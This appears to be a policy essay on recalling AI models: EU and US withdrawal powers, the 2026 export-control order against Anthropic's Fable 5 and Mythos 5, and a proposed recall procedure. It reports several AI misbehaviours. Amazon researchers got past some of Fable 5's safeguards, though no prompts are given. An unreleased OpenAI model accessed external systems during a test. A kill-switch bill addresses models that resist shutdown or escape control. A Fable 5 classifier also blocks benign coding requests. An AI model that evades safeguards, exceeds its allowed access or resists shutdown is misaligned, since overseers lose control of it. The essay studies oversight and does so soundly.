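A developer of open weights can still warn people. It can put a notice on the download page, publish a corrected version and write to the companies that host the model. Hugging Face also lets developers require an account and contact details before a download, which gives them a list of people to email. The list won't include anyone who got the files from a friend or another website. A warning is still worth sending, because most people who run a model don't want to run a dangerous one. Many would switch to the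 corrected version if it worked as well for them.

Takedowns work best on large hosts. If a few companies serve most of the public's requests for an open-weight model, persuading them to switch versions could protect many people quickly, even though thousands of private copies remain. Those companies could also put a filter around the old version, as the original developer would with a hosted model. Removing the files from Hugging Face mainly makes the model harder for new users to find and download. It doesn't delete existing copies, and replacements can soon appear online, as they did with WizardLM-2.

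A takedown can also do some harm if the developer deletes the download page along with its warning, because people who already have the model lose the most obvious place to learn what is wrong. It would be better to remove the files but leave the page up, with a description of the fault and a link to the repaired version. Programs that fetch the model automatically would then fail, and the people running them could check the page to find out why.

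Licences give developers limited power to recall copies that customers hold. Microsoft released WizardLM-2 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants "perpetual" and "irrevocable" copyright permission, so Microsoft had no clear right to make people stop using their copies. Other licences give developers more control. The OpenRAIL-M licence, which came with early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, requires users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. Meta's Llama licences require users to delete the model if Meta ends the agreement, but Meta may end it only if the user has broken its terms, and a defect in the model isn't a breach by the user.

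A developer that wants the power to recall open weights would have to write it into the licence before release. Even then, it could enforce the clause only against people it can identify. A bank or a hospital would probably comply, since it has lawyers and a reputation to protect. Someone who keeps the model to misuse it would not comply, and might want it more because of the published fault.

A recall notice that explains exactly how to trigger dangerous behaviour helps honest users test their copies, but attackers can use the same details on copies nobody will ever repair. The provider of a hosted model can fix the fault before publishing the details, but with open weights there is no date by which everyone has the fix. The developer can reasonably describe the danger and the affected versions in public and give the prompts that trigger the behaviour only to hosts and other users it trusts,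 though other people may find those prompts themselves.

O'Brien and colleagues conclude that developers of the most capable models should keep control of access and be careful about partners who hold the weights. For recalls alone, that is hard to dispute. But some customers want a model that its developer can't control. A researcher who has downloaded a model can repeat an experiment in ten years, and a company with its own copy can be sure that its supplier won't replace the model on four weeks' notice. After Google's reroutings of 2026, more customers may want a copy nobody else can change, and a safety fix won't reach those copies unless the customers install it.

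## Who can order an AI model withdrawn, and what happened when the US government did?

In the AI cases so far, the developer decided whether to withdraw its model. OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o and Microsoft took down WizardLM-2 without being ordered to. Google removed Gemma from AI Studio after a senator's complaint, which had no legal force. A government needs legal authority to order a model withdrawn against the developer's wishes.

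### Powers in the EU and the United States

The EU AI Act contains two powers to order a withdrawal. Article 79 covers AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a program that screens job applicants. A national market surveillance authority must investigate a system if it has good reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. If the authority finds the system breaks the Act, it orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. If the company doesn't comply, the authority can take the system off its national market. The European Commission and the authorities of other member states then have three months to object.

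Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model inside such products. It can fine a provider that ignores the request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the Commission's AI Office may hold talks with the provider, and the Commission can make any commitments the provider offers legally binding.

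Both articles have applied since 2 August 2026. Authorities can use Article 79 against prohibited systems now, but they can't use it to enforce the duties for high-risk systems until those duties start, in December 2027 at the earliest.

No US federal law provides a recall power designed for AI models. Congress has not agreed on a federal framework, which leaves AI to state laws and general statutes, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act creates a procedure for recalling a model. General statutes can still affect models. In 2021, for example, the Federal Trade Commission settled a consumer-protection case against the photo app Everalbum, requiring it to delete face-recognition models built from users' photos. In June 2026, the Commerce Department turned to export control law.

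### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. The two share an underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations that use it to defend computer systems.

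On Thursday evening Amazon called administration officials about a report that described its researchers getting past some of Fable 5's safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies also called. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells it computing power, so it stood to lose money from a shutdown. This suggests its concern was sincere, though not that it was justified.

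The government and Anthropic describe Friday differently. An official told Axios the government had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1pm, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and provided no details of the threat. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he refused, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

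At 5:21pm Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed government approval before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere, including its own employees. Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick warned of civil and criminal penalties.

Anthropic shut both models down for everyone, although US citizens could lawfully have kept using them. It announced the shutdown that evening in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10pm, less than five hours after the letter arrived.

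Mythos 5 came back first. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for that model, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the model went to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 stayed offline, even though it had the stronger safeguards. The government was evidently more willing to rely on a list of known users than on a filter on a model open to the public.

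The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in exchange, Anthropic promised to search for and address security risks, tell the government about malicious use, and help write standards for later models. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products on 1 July. For customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, Anthropic promised only to restore access as quickly as possible.

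### What Anthropic changed

The remedy Anthropic describes is a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company did not report any change to Fable 5's weights. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Some information may occasionally still get through, but the company considers it too vague to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the user gets a notice and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

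The fallback to Opus 4.8 may send a blocked request to a model that can do the same thing, unless that model's own safeguards refuse it. According to Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 could identify the same software flaws as Fable 5 had in Amazon's report. It could also reproduce the one case in which Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. This matters little if Anthropic is right that the behaviour was routine defensive work, but if the behaviour itself was dangerous, the fallback only moves the problem to another model. The fallback does protect against the larger worry, that a user might reach abilities that only the newer model has.

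The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably benign, so that an attacker who got slightly past them would still be far from anything harmful. It calls this a safety margin and says Amazon's technique reached only into the margin. By this account, the fix strengthened a margin that nobody had gotten all the way through, while interrupting programmers more often. Anthropic promised to reduce these false alarms but did not publish their rate.

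Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This is better evidence than a company's own tests, but only Anthropic's account of the results is public. It also doesn't show whether the new classifier was necessary, since CAISI apparently considered the old safeguards strong too.

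The 99% figure covers one technique, and Anthropic did not say how many attempts it is based on or how much the testers varied them. The company expects people to find more bypasses and opened a programme for security researchers to report them.

### What customers and resellers experienced

Companies whose software used Fable 5 lost access without warning, even if all their staff were American. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that products that automatically adopt the newest model were especially exposed. Customers who had pinned an older Claude model could keep using it, because Anthropic's other models stayed available. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few companies can have come to depend on it, but a shutdown after a year would have done far more harm.

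Greenberg Traurig advised companies to search their systems for aliases, routing rules and fallback settings that might still lead to either model, and to record when they suspended access and what they used instead. Opus 4.8 was an obvious substitute, but the firm warned that a business might first have to check it against its validation procedures and its promises to customers.

Resellers that build Claude into products such as sales or coding tools pass the model's answers on to their own users, some of whom are foreign nationals. Greenberg Traurig thought these companies might need their own controls to keep those users from accessing a restricted model. Anthropic's complete shutdown mostly spared them that work, which would have become pressing if Anthropic had found a way to keep serving only Americans.

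Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the directive set aside.

The shutdown may also have made future recalls harder. *The First Recall* (adhix, 2026), an essay written while the model was offline, predicted that businesses would move important work to open-weight models, which an order to a single provider cannot switch off.

### Which parts of a recall took place?

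Anthropic used the word "recalling", and under the EU's definition, disabling a model that customers already use is a recall. The Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement, which is legally different from a recall. It did not have to find a defect, and it did not order Anthropic to repair anything. The episode had some element of all four parts of a recall in the broader sense, but officials and Anthropic handled much of it in private.

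| Part | What happened | What was missing or private |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Amazon reported a bypass, and officials judged it a threat to national security | The government published no finding and gave Anthropic no details in its letter |
| Notice | Anthropic announced the shutdown the same evening | Customers had no time to prepare |
| Remedy | Anthropic suspended both models, then added a classifier to Fable 5 | The government published no standard that the fix had to meet |
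| Accounting | Anthropic described the fix and gave one success rate | CAISI's results do not appear to be public, and nobody has said how often people used the bypass |

Anthropic could probably have filled the last gap. It had required customers to let it keep Fable 5 data for 30 days so that it could investigate bypasses. When it shut the model down, every conversation was at most three days old, well within that period. The company could have searched them for earlier uses of Amazon's technique and published the number without identifying anyone. It said that nobody had told it of a bypass that led to harm, which is weaker than saying it had looked and found none.

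The confidential finding troubled members of both parties. On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives sent the Commerce Department twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). They asked which tests supported the decision, whether other models had the same ability, whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem, and what would have to happen before the model could return. By contrast, NHTSA has to publish its reasons before it can order a car recall.

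In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the government had relied on its own evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call, and that CAISI was responsible for such assessments (S&P Global, 2026). He confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the letter and said the law did not require them to. If CAISI did assess the model before the order, its analysis would be the closest thing to a finding of a defect, and publishing even a summary would have let outsiders judge it.

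### The case for and against the shutdown

The government had serious grounds for concern. Anthropic had restricted Mythos because of how it could be misused, and only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using the same abilities. Within three days of release, a company that both sides trusted had found a way past some of those safeguards. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks said the bypass made a cyber weapon usable. Another person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix or pause the model instead of dismissing the report as an isolated case.

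Anthropic objected that a narrow bypass should not be enough to justify "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". It argued that every company's safeguards have similar holes, so the same standard would stop almost all new releases. It tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All the models it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

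Some outside experts agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had seen Amazon's report through Anthropic, told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions people ask when defending a system. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

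The public evidence favours Anthropic's account of what Amazon's researchers obtained. If other available models could do the same work, taking Fable 5 offline did little to stop anyone from doing it. But the government could reasonably worry about what the next person would obtain. A small hole in the safeguards, found in three days, might be the first of many, and the model behind them was more capable than GPT-5.5. Anthropic answered that testers had spent thousands of hours before the release without finding a universal bypass, meaning one that opens up a wide range of dangerous abilities. On 30 June it could still say that nobody had found one, although the public had been unable to attack the model for most of the time since the release.

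There is also a good argument for suspending a model before the facts are clear, since a provider can restore it in a day and no one can undo a cyberattack on a hospital. If officials believed there was even a modest chance of a serious attack, two and a half weeks without a new model was tolerable, especially since customers still had the old ones. Regulators reasoned similarly when they restricted the Airbus A320 before anyone had proved what caused the JetBlue incident.

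However, the A320 case shows that an urgent order can still be specific. On the day of the alert, EASA named the faulty software version, an acceptable replacement and the conditions for flying again. If Anthropic's source is right about the 1pm call, the company got a deadline of 90 minutes and no description of what to fix. Sacks's account implies that the company declined a chance to make a repair. Publishing the exchanges between the company and the government would help settle whether it had that chance, which affects whether the order was a last resort.

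Many people also doubted the government's motives. In March, the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the June order as further proof that the Pentagon had been right. Sacks denied any connection. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its model was. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it*, quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who likened the company's press releases to descriptions of a munition. If regulators treat a company's candour as evidence against it, other developers may disclose less about their models' dangers. adhix also raises this risk.

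### Was export control the right instrument?

Export controls restrict who may receive a technology, so they are a poor way to deal with a faulty safeguard. If Anthropic had been able to check its users' nationality, it could have obeyed the order by cutting off foreign users, such as a British hospital or a Canadian law firm, while leaving the bypass open to criminals with US citizenship. The order protected the public from the bypass only because Anthropic could not carry it out as written.

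The order may also have slowed the repair. Many of Anthropic's staff are foreign nationals, and until the second letter of 26 June they needed a licence to work with the models. Rozenshtein, a law professor, warned at the time that such a rule could shut out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

The letter's legal basis is also uncertain. Mayer Brown, a law firm, identifies two grounds in it. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence will use an item. That regulation concerns specific countries, including China and Russia, but Lutnick applied the licence requirement to all foreign nationals.

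The main dispute is whether answering a question over the internet exports anything. A Fable 5 user receives text, not the model's weights. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department concluded that using cloud software remotely was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the counterargument that foreign laboratories can extract part of the technology by training their own models on Fable's answers. It finds this unconvincing because the rules don't treat sharing ordinary compiled software with foreigners in the US as a controlled release, even though a skilled engineer can reverse-engineer its source code.

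Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government. He thinks some of a model's outputs, such as help with a cyberattack, could count as controlled technology. That would support a ban on those outputs, but a ban on all foreign access would need proof that Anthropic's filters could not separate them from other outputs.

Export control did have the one practical advantage of working at once. The department can send such a letter without public consultation, and a company that disagrees has to comply first and argue later. Kessler told the committee that companies now know the bureau has tools to limit a model's distribution if they don't follow the voluntary testing arrangements that President Trump ordered in June. Developers therefore have a reason to cooperate, but they still don't know what would trigger the next letter.

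### Proposals for a statutory power

Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to stop a dangerous model. Days before the order, it published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which proposes a legal power to block or deter deployments that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm. The rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending. Independent evaluators would review the tests, and the law would include protections against misuse of the power. The evaluator in OpenAI's proposal, published eight days earlier, could not block a release, whereas Anthropic's plan would let the government block or reverse one, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

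After the order, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of bypasses. The draft scale measures how far a bypass takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. Amazon's discovery would score low on the first of these if Anthropic's tests of other models are right. A scale like this would have given the two sides something specific to argue about on 12 June. The scores would be more convincing if someone other than the developer assigned them.

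The most detailed bill on shutdowns came in July from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (Lieu, 2026) would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to suspend or shut down a model after a serious incident, in proportion to the danger. The company would have to preserve the weights, notify users where practicable and confirm compliance, which the department would verify by audit or inspection and report to Congress. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours. If the department didn't reply within five days, the order would stand, and the company could also go to a federal appeals court. A company that defied an order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

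The bill covers several things missing in June, especially notice and verification, but it probably would not have authorised the June order. It applies to incidents such as a model resisting shutdown, escaping its operator's control, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct. It excludes anything that happens in structured testing, which is where Amazon's researchers found the bypass. The department would have to wait for an incident in the real world, while NHTSA can act on a defect before anyone is hurt. The bill also sets no conditions for switching a model back on, which the four House members, including Lieu, had asked about.

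In late November the bill was still in committee. Lieu, newly elected to the House Democratic leadership, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). In September the Senate blocked an attempt by Republican Senator John Kennedy to advance his own bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, by unanimous consent, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working that month on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws.

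In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) also proposes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the laboratories, and a government power to block risky training. He suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor. Most of these measures would apply before a model's release, so they might prevent some recalls, but they would not cover how a provider should carry one out. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the reception outside Anthropic was unenthusiastic.

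## What would a workable recall procedure for an AI model contain?

The 2026 proposals mostly deal with who may order a model withdrawn. An earlier paper covers what the developer should then do. In September 2023, O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published a plan for responding to a model that turns out to be dangerous after its release. They borrowed much of it from cybersecurity, where companies prepare for break-ins.

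### The 2023 proposal

The paper offers a range of measures because a company that can only shut a model down will hesitate to do so. Besides blocking users and filtering answers, a developer can limit access to approved users, reduce how much text the model can consider at once, or disconnect it from tools such as a web browser. Shutdowns also vary in severity. The company can take the model off the market, cut power to the servers, destroy the weights, or bar the model's return until independent reviewers approve it.

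The developer does much of the work before any incident, by listing the ways its model could cause a catastrophe and setting a trigger for each. In one example, the trigger is evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The developer then calls an emergency meeting and decides to let only safety-critical customers keep the model and to move everyone else to an older one.

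The developer also has to decide in advance who may act. O'Brien and colleagues don't recommend a particular division of authority, but they mention Toyota's factories, where any worker on the line can pull a cord to stop production. In one of their hypothetical cases, a model starts misbehaving at one in the morning, and by five the night security team has worked out that something is seriously wrong. The chief executive is asleep, but the team's leader shuts the model down because the written plan allows it.

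The paper warns that monitoring can produce so many false alarms that staff stop believing them, and that automated systems can fail faster than people can react. In 2012 a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. A company that withdraws its model may lose customers to a less careful competitor, so the paper suggests that developers could share some of the cost of withdrawals, as shipowners do through mutual insurance.

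Withdrawals were also easier in the early days. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, before many businesses depended on either.

The plan is designed for catastrophes, and it ends with repair, testing and a review of what went wrong. It has no step for the developer to measure how much of the model's use the repair covers, which is a large gap when some customers pin old versions.

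### What developers promise now

Companies have since adopted parts of the proposal. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) reports that this has led to concrete safety improvements, but gives no examples. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which assesses AI companies' safety practices, found it unclear how the companies were using the agreement.

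Many developers have also published conditions for stopping. Of the twelve companies that METR, an independent evaluator, compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine had conditions for halting deployment plans and eight for halting development. These conditions mostly apply when a model becomes dangerous before its safeguards are ready. Cancelling a release is much easier than taking a model away from customers who have built products on it.

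The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains the clearest commitment to take back a released model. Companies can sign the Code to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers from the most advanced models. If those risks are no longer acceptable, or soon won't be, the company must restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary". The company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the Code gives no deadline for acting.

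The Code does set deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. They run from when the company learns that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

The company then sends an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. So a regulator may hear about a death within ten days, but nobody has to tell the customers who are still using the model.

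OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes an incident response plan that covers detection, severity, containment and the search for a root cause. OpenAI has teams to carry it out and promises to meet legal reporting deadlines. But the published framework has no trigger for withdrawing a released model, no deadline of OpenAI's own for containing an incident, and no measure of completion. The internal plan may be more specific.

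Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is clearer about who decides, giving the final say on deployment to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. In the version that took effect on 8 July 2026, a week after Fable 5 returned, the sections on governance and risk reports contain no recall procedure. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider pausing" development or deployment to make its models safer. It also promises to report noteworthy changes to its safeguards, but generally in its next risk report. Those reports come out every three to six months, which is too slow for a customer who needs to know whether to trust an answer today.

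Developers sometimes stop work voluntarily. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run after an unreleased model accessed external systems during a test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). But OpenAI could pause that run without taking a product away from anyone.

### How urgent is the recall?

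A recall procedure needs severity classes, because a model that gives fatal advice requires a different response from one that misspells place names. The FDA's three recall classes for medical devices adapt easily to AI models. The suggested deadlines below run from when the provider confirms the fault.

| Class | Danger | Restriction | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Death, serious injury or a large-scale attack is reasonably likely | Within 4 hours | To every customer within 24 hours, with phone calls to safety-critical customers first |
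| 2 | Harm is likely to be temporary, or serious harm is unlikely | Within 3 days | To affected customers within a week |
| 3 | The fault is unlikely to harm anyone | None; the provider fixes it in a later release | An entry in a public log |

The provider should be able to change the class as it learns more. A model that flatters its users might start in class 2 and move to class 1 if people report that it encouraged them to stop taking their medicine. Starting with the more serious class is safer when the evidence is unclear, because the provider can lift a restriction in minutes.

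### The procedure in eight steps

| Step | Owner | Evidence | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Record the defect and the affected versions | Incident lead | Failing prompts and answers; a list of models, system prompts, filters and hosts | The provider loses the logs or overlooks a version |
| 2. Restrict the dangerous use | Duty officer | Time of the change; a test on each host | People come to harm while engineers look for a repair |
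| 3. Notify customers, hosts and authorities | Customer and legal teams | Dated notices and replies | People keep relying on a model they don't know is faulty |
| 4. Issue the remedy | Model team | Test results for the old and new versions | The repair breaks something else |
| 5. Deal with pinned versions and outside copies | Account managers, with the hosting companies | Traffic on old versions; written replies from people who hold copies | The repair reaches only the alias |
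| 6. Verify installation and effect | Testers who did not write the repair | Hashes from every server; fresh tests; a sample of live answers | The records are correct but the model is still dangerous |
| 7. Publish completion | Safety officer | Share of use repaired; exposure; an estimate of what the provider can't measure | A convenient denominator hides the remaining risk |
| 8. Close or reopen | An executive who does not run the product, with an outside reviewer for class 1 | A signed decision based on criteria set in step 1 | The recall ends because people have lost interest |

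The first step depends on records that the provider kept before anything went wrong. The European Commission's Code warns that information about an incident may be lost or overwritten by the time a company learns of it, and signatories promise to keep their incident records for at least five years. The provider should also write down its criteria for closing the recall at the start, because once the repair is finished it will be tempted to choose criteria the repair already meets.

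The restriction comes before the remedy because it needs less testing. Under the Code, a provider that deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its earlier safety assessment must complete a new assessment before releasing the change. New weights might require this, but a filter that only blocks certain answers probably would not. The provider can therefore add the filter on the first day and take longer to test the new weights.

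Someone other than the person who runs the product should close the recall. Under the Code, a company can make the executives in charge of research or products responsible for responding to serious incidents. That makes sense during the emergency, because they control the engineers, but they also have the most to gain from declaring it over. The Code provides for a separate executive, such as a chief risk officer, to monitor how the company manages its risks, and that person would be a better choice to close the recall.

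For the sixth step, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) recommends testing safeguards both separately and together. Separate tests show which part is weak, while tests of the whole system can reveal faults that arise only when the parts interact, such as when a filter checks the model's first answer but not a later correction.

### The invented recall from start to finish

Suppose a provider's model handles 10 million requests a day, including 5,000 questions about drug doses, and gives a dangerous answer to one in 50 of those questions. Of the dose questions, 4,000 come from hospitals on pinned snapshots, 900 come through the alias, and 100 go to copies that customers run themselves.

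Suppose that at 9am on a Monday, a hospital pharmacist reports that the model recommended ten times the safe dose of a drug. The incident lead saves the logs and has staff test each saved version of the model with 500 dosing questions. By 11am, every version has given about ten dangerous answers, so none is safe to restore. This is a class 1 recall because a wrong dose can kill.

At noon the customer team starts phoning the hospitals. At 1pm the duty officer blocks all answers about doses on the hosted versions. The block stops 49 safe answers for every dangerous one. The hospitals go back to the printed or electronic dose tables that their contracts require them to keep ready.

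By Tuesday morning all 10,000 customers have received a notice that lists the affected versions, describes the danger and tells them what to do. The provider has also informed the cloud companies that host its model and any authorities that require a report. The filter misses 5% of dose questions, so the hosted versions still give about five dangerous answers a day, and the customers' copies give another two.

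The repaired model is ready on day 7. Independent testers have asked it 30,000 fresh dose questions without getting a dangerous answer, which puts the 95% upper bound on the rate of dangerous answers at 1 in 10,000. They have also checked that it still answers harmless medical questions. The provider points the alias to the repaired model and lifts the block there. The repair now covers 70% of all requests but only 18% of dose questions, because most dose questions come from the hospitals.

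The old snapshots stay online behind the block until day 30, so that hospitals can test the new one. After that, requests to the old snapshots return an error. By then, 97 of the 100 customers with their own copies have either sent the hash of the repaired version or confirmed that they deleted the model. The other three have not replied. The provider estimates that their copies handle 10,000 requests a day, so it reports that the repair covers 99.9% of use and counts those three as unrepaired. If their users ask about doses as often as users of the other copies do, the three customers' copies give one dangerous answer about every 25 days.

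The block matters more than the repair in the first month. If no hospital moves and no copy holder acts before day 30, the model gives about 200 dangerous answers between the pharmacist's report and that day, compared with about 2,600 without the block.

### When may the provider close it?

The provider set four criteria on the first day:

- No hosted request can reach a faulty version on any company's servers.
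- The upper bound on dangerous answers is no higher than 1 in 10,000, in live use as well as in tests.
- Everyone known to hold a copy has either confirmed the repair or received three notices.
- An outside reviewer has checked the figures, and the provider has published them.

The second criterion takes the longest to meet. From day 30 the provider samples 1,000 live dose answers a day, with the hospitals' permission, and another model grades them. Since the grader misses one dangerous answer in ten, the provider needs 33,000 answers without a detected failure, so the recall can close on day 63 at the earliest. A single dangerous answer in the sample would delay closing until about day 83, or later if the answer had a new cause.

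On day 63 the provider can close the recall, listing the three customers who have not replied as unrepaired. It should reopen the recall if someone finds a wording that makes the model give the wrong doses again, if a forgotten server is found, or if one of those three customers proves to be a busy clinic.

Other defects need different criteria for closing a recall. If the fault were a way around the safeguards against weapons advice, the provider could require the model to withstand a set number of hours of attacks by skilled testers instead of using the failure rate. If the model had open weights, the provider could close the recall for its own servers but should leave the warning on the download page indefinitely.

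### Would customers ignore the notices?

The Frontier Model Forum argues that if the law defines reportable incidents too broadly, the serious ones will be lost among the many reports. Customers could miss important notices for the same reason. A provider that sent a notice for every safety patch might send several a week, and a hospital's IT department would soon stop reading them.

Severity classes are a good answer to this, since class 3 faults would appear only in a log. But they give providers a reason to call a fault minor. An auditor could check a sample of class 3 entries each year, much as the FDA can inspect a device maker's reasons for not reporting a correction. Notices should also be specific, because "Do not use snapshot B for drug doses" is harder to ignore than a general message about improved safety.

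### Would publicity help attackers or discourage reporting?

Publicizing an accidental fault does little harm. A warning that a model gives wrong drug doses gives an attacker almost no help, because anyone can already ask the model about doses. A notice about a jailbreak is riskier if it includes the prompt.

The provider can withhold the prompt until the repair is in place, as security researchers do with software flaws. Under the European Commission's Code, a company may not normally delay publication of outside evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days. A provider could accept the same limit for its own technical details, with exceptions if many unrepaired copies remain. During the delay, an outside tester should have the full details so that someone independent can check the fix.

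The worry that a recall duty would make companies share less is harder to answer. The Frontier Model Forum warns that if sharing a problem with other companies can trigger a duty to report it, companies will limit what they share. Its members would benefit from lighter duties, but the argument is plausible, since a company's lawyer might well advise against telling competitors about a suspected bypass.

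One solution is to start the time limit for a recall when the provider confirms the fault in its own model. A competitor's warning alone would not start it. Some companies might then avoid looking for faults, so the rule also needs the standard NHTSA applies to carmakers, which counts what a company should have known. Reporting a fault should not count as an admission of wrongdoing, a principle the Code already recognises for serious incidents.

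### Would a sudden withdrawal hurt the people who depend on the model?

O'Brien and colleagues accept that shutting down a model might lead to deaths in some industries. They want customers to arrange a fallback, which could be an older model, ordinary software or a person. They also suggest exceptions in contracts that guarantee uptime, so that a provider doesn't rush a dangerous model back into service to avoid paying penalties.

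A fallback can share the fault of the model it replaces, as every older snapshot did in the invented recall. In O'Brien and colleagues' night-time case, the company refuses to bring back any earlier model until it knows whether that model could misbehave in the same way. For the most critical uses, the fallback should therefore not be another version of the same model. Customers should also rehearse switching to the fallback, because a hospital that last opened its dose tables two years ago may find them out of date.

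Preparation can't remove all the harm. A small clinic may have no pharmacist on duty when the model stops answering, and someone who talks to a chatbot every night may have no substitute. This harm is a reason to choose the narrowest restriction that works. Blocking dose answers affected 5,000 requests a day at most, while shutting down the hosted model would have stopped 9.5 million.

### Would a fixed procedure slow urgent repairs?

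The procedure has to let the duty officer restrict the model first and complete the record afterwards, because an engineer who can fix a dangerous fault in ten minutes shouldn't have to wait for forms and a committee's approval. Some restrictions can be automatic, although a badly set trigger could take a model offline unnecessarily.

The Frontier Model Forum also objects to short reporting deadlines, because a company that has to explain the cause too early will either guess or divert people from the repair. The Code avoids most of this problem by leaving the root cause out of the first report. Regulators could do the same for recalls by asking on the first day only what the provider has seen, which versions are affected and what the provider has restricted.

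Skipping steps can also cause delays. A quick fix like OpenAI's Sunday-night prompt change in 2025 is worth making, but someone still has to check whether it worked. The Frontier Model Forum expects companies with rehearsed plans and established contacts to respond better than those that improvise under pressure. It is most important to avoid delay before anybody acts, while staff are still arguing about who is allowed to switch off the feature.
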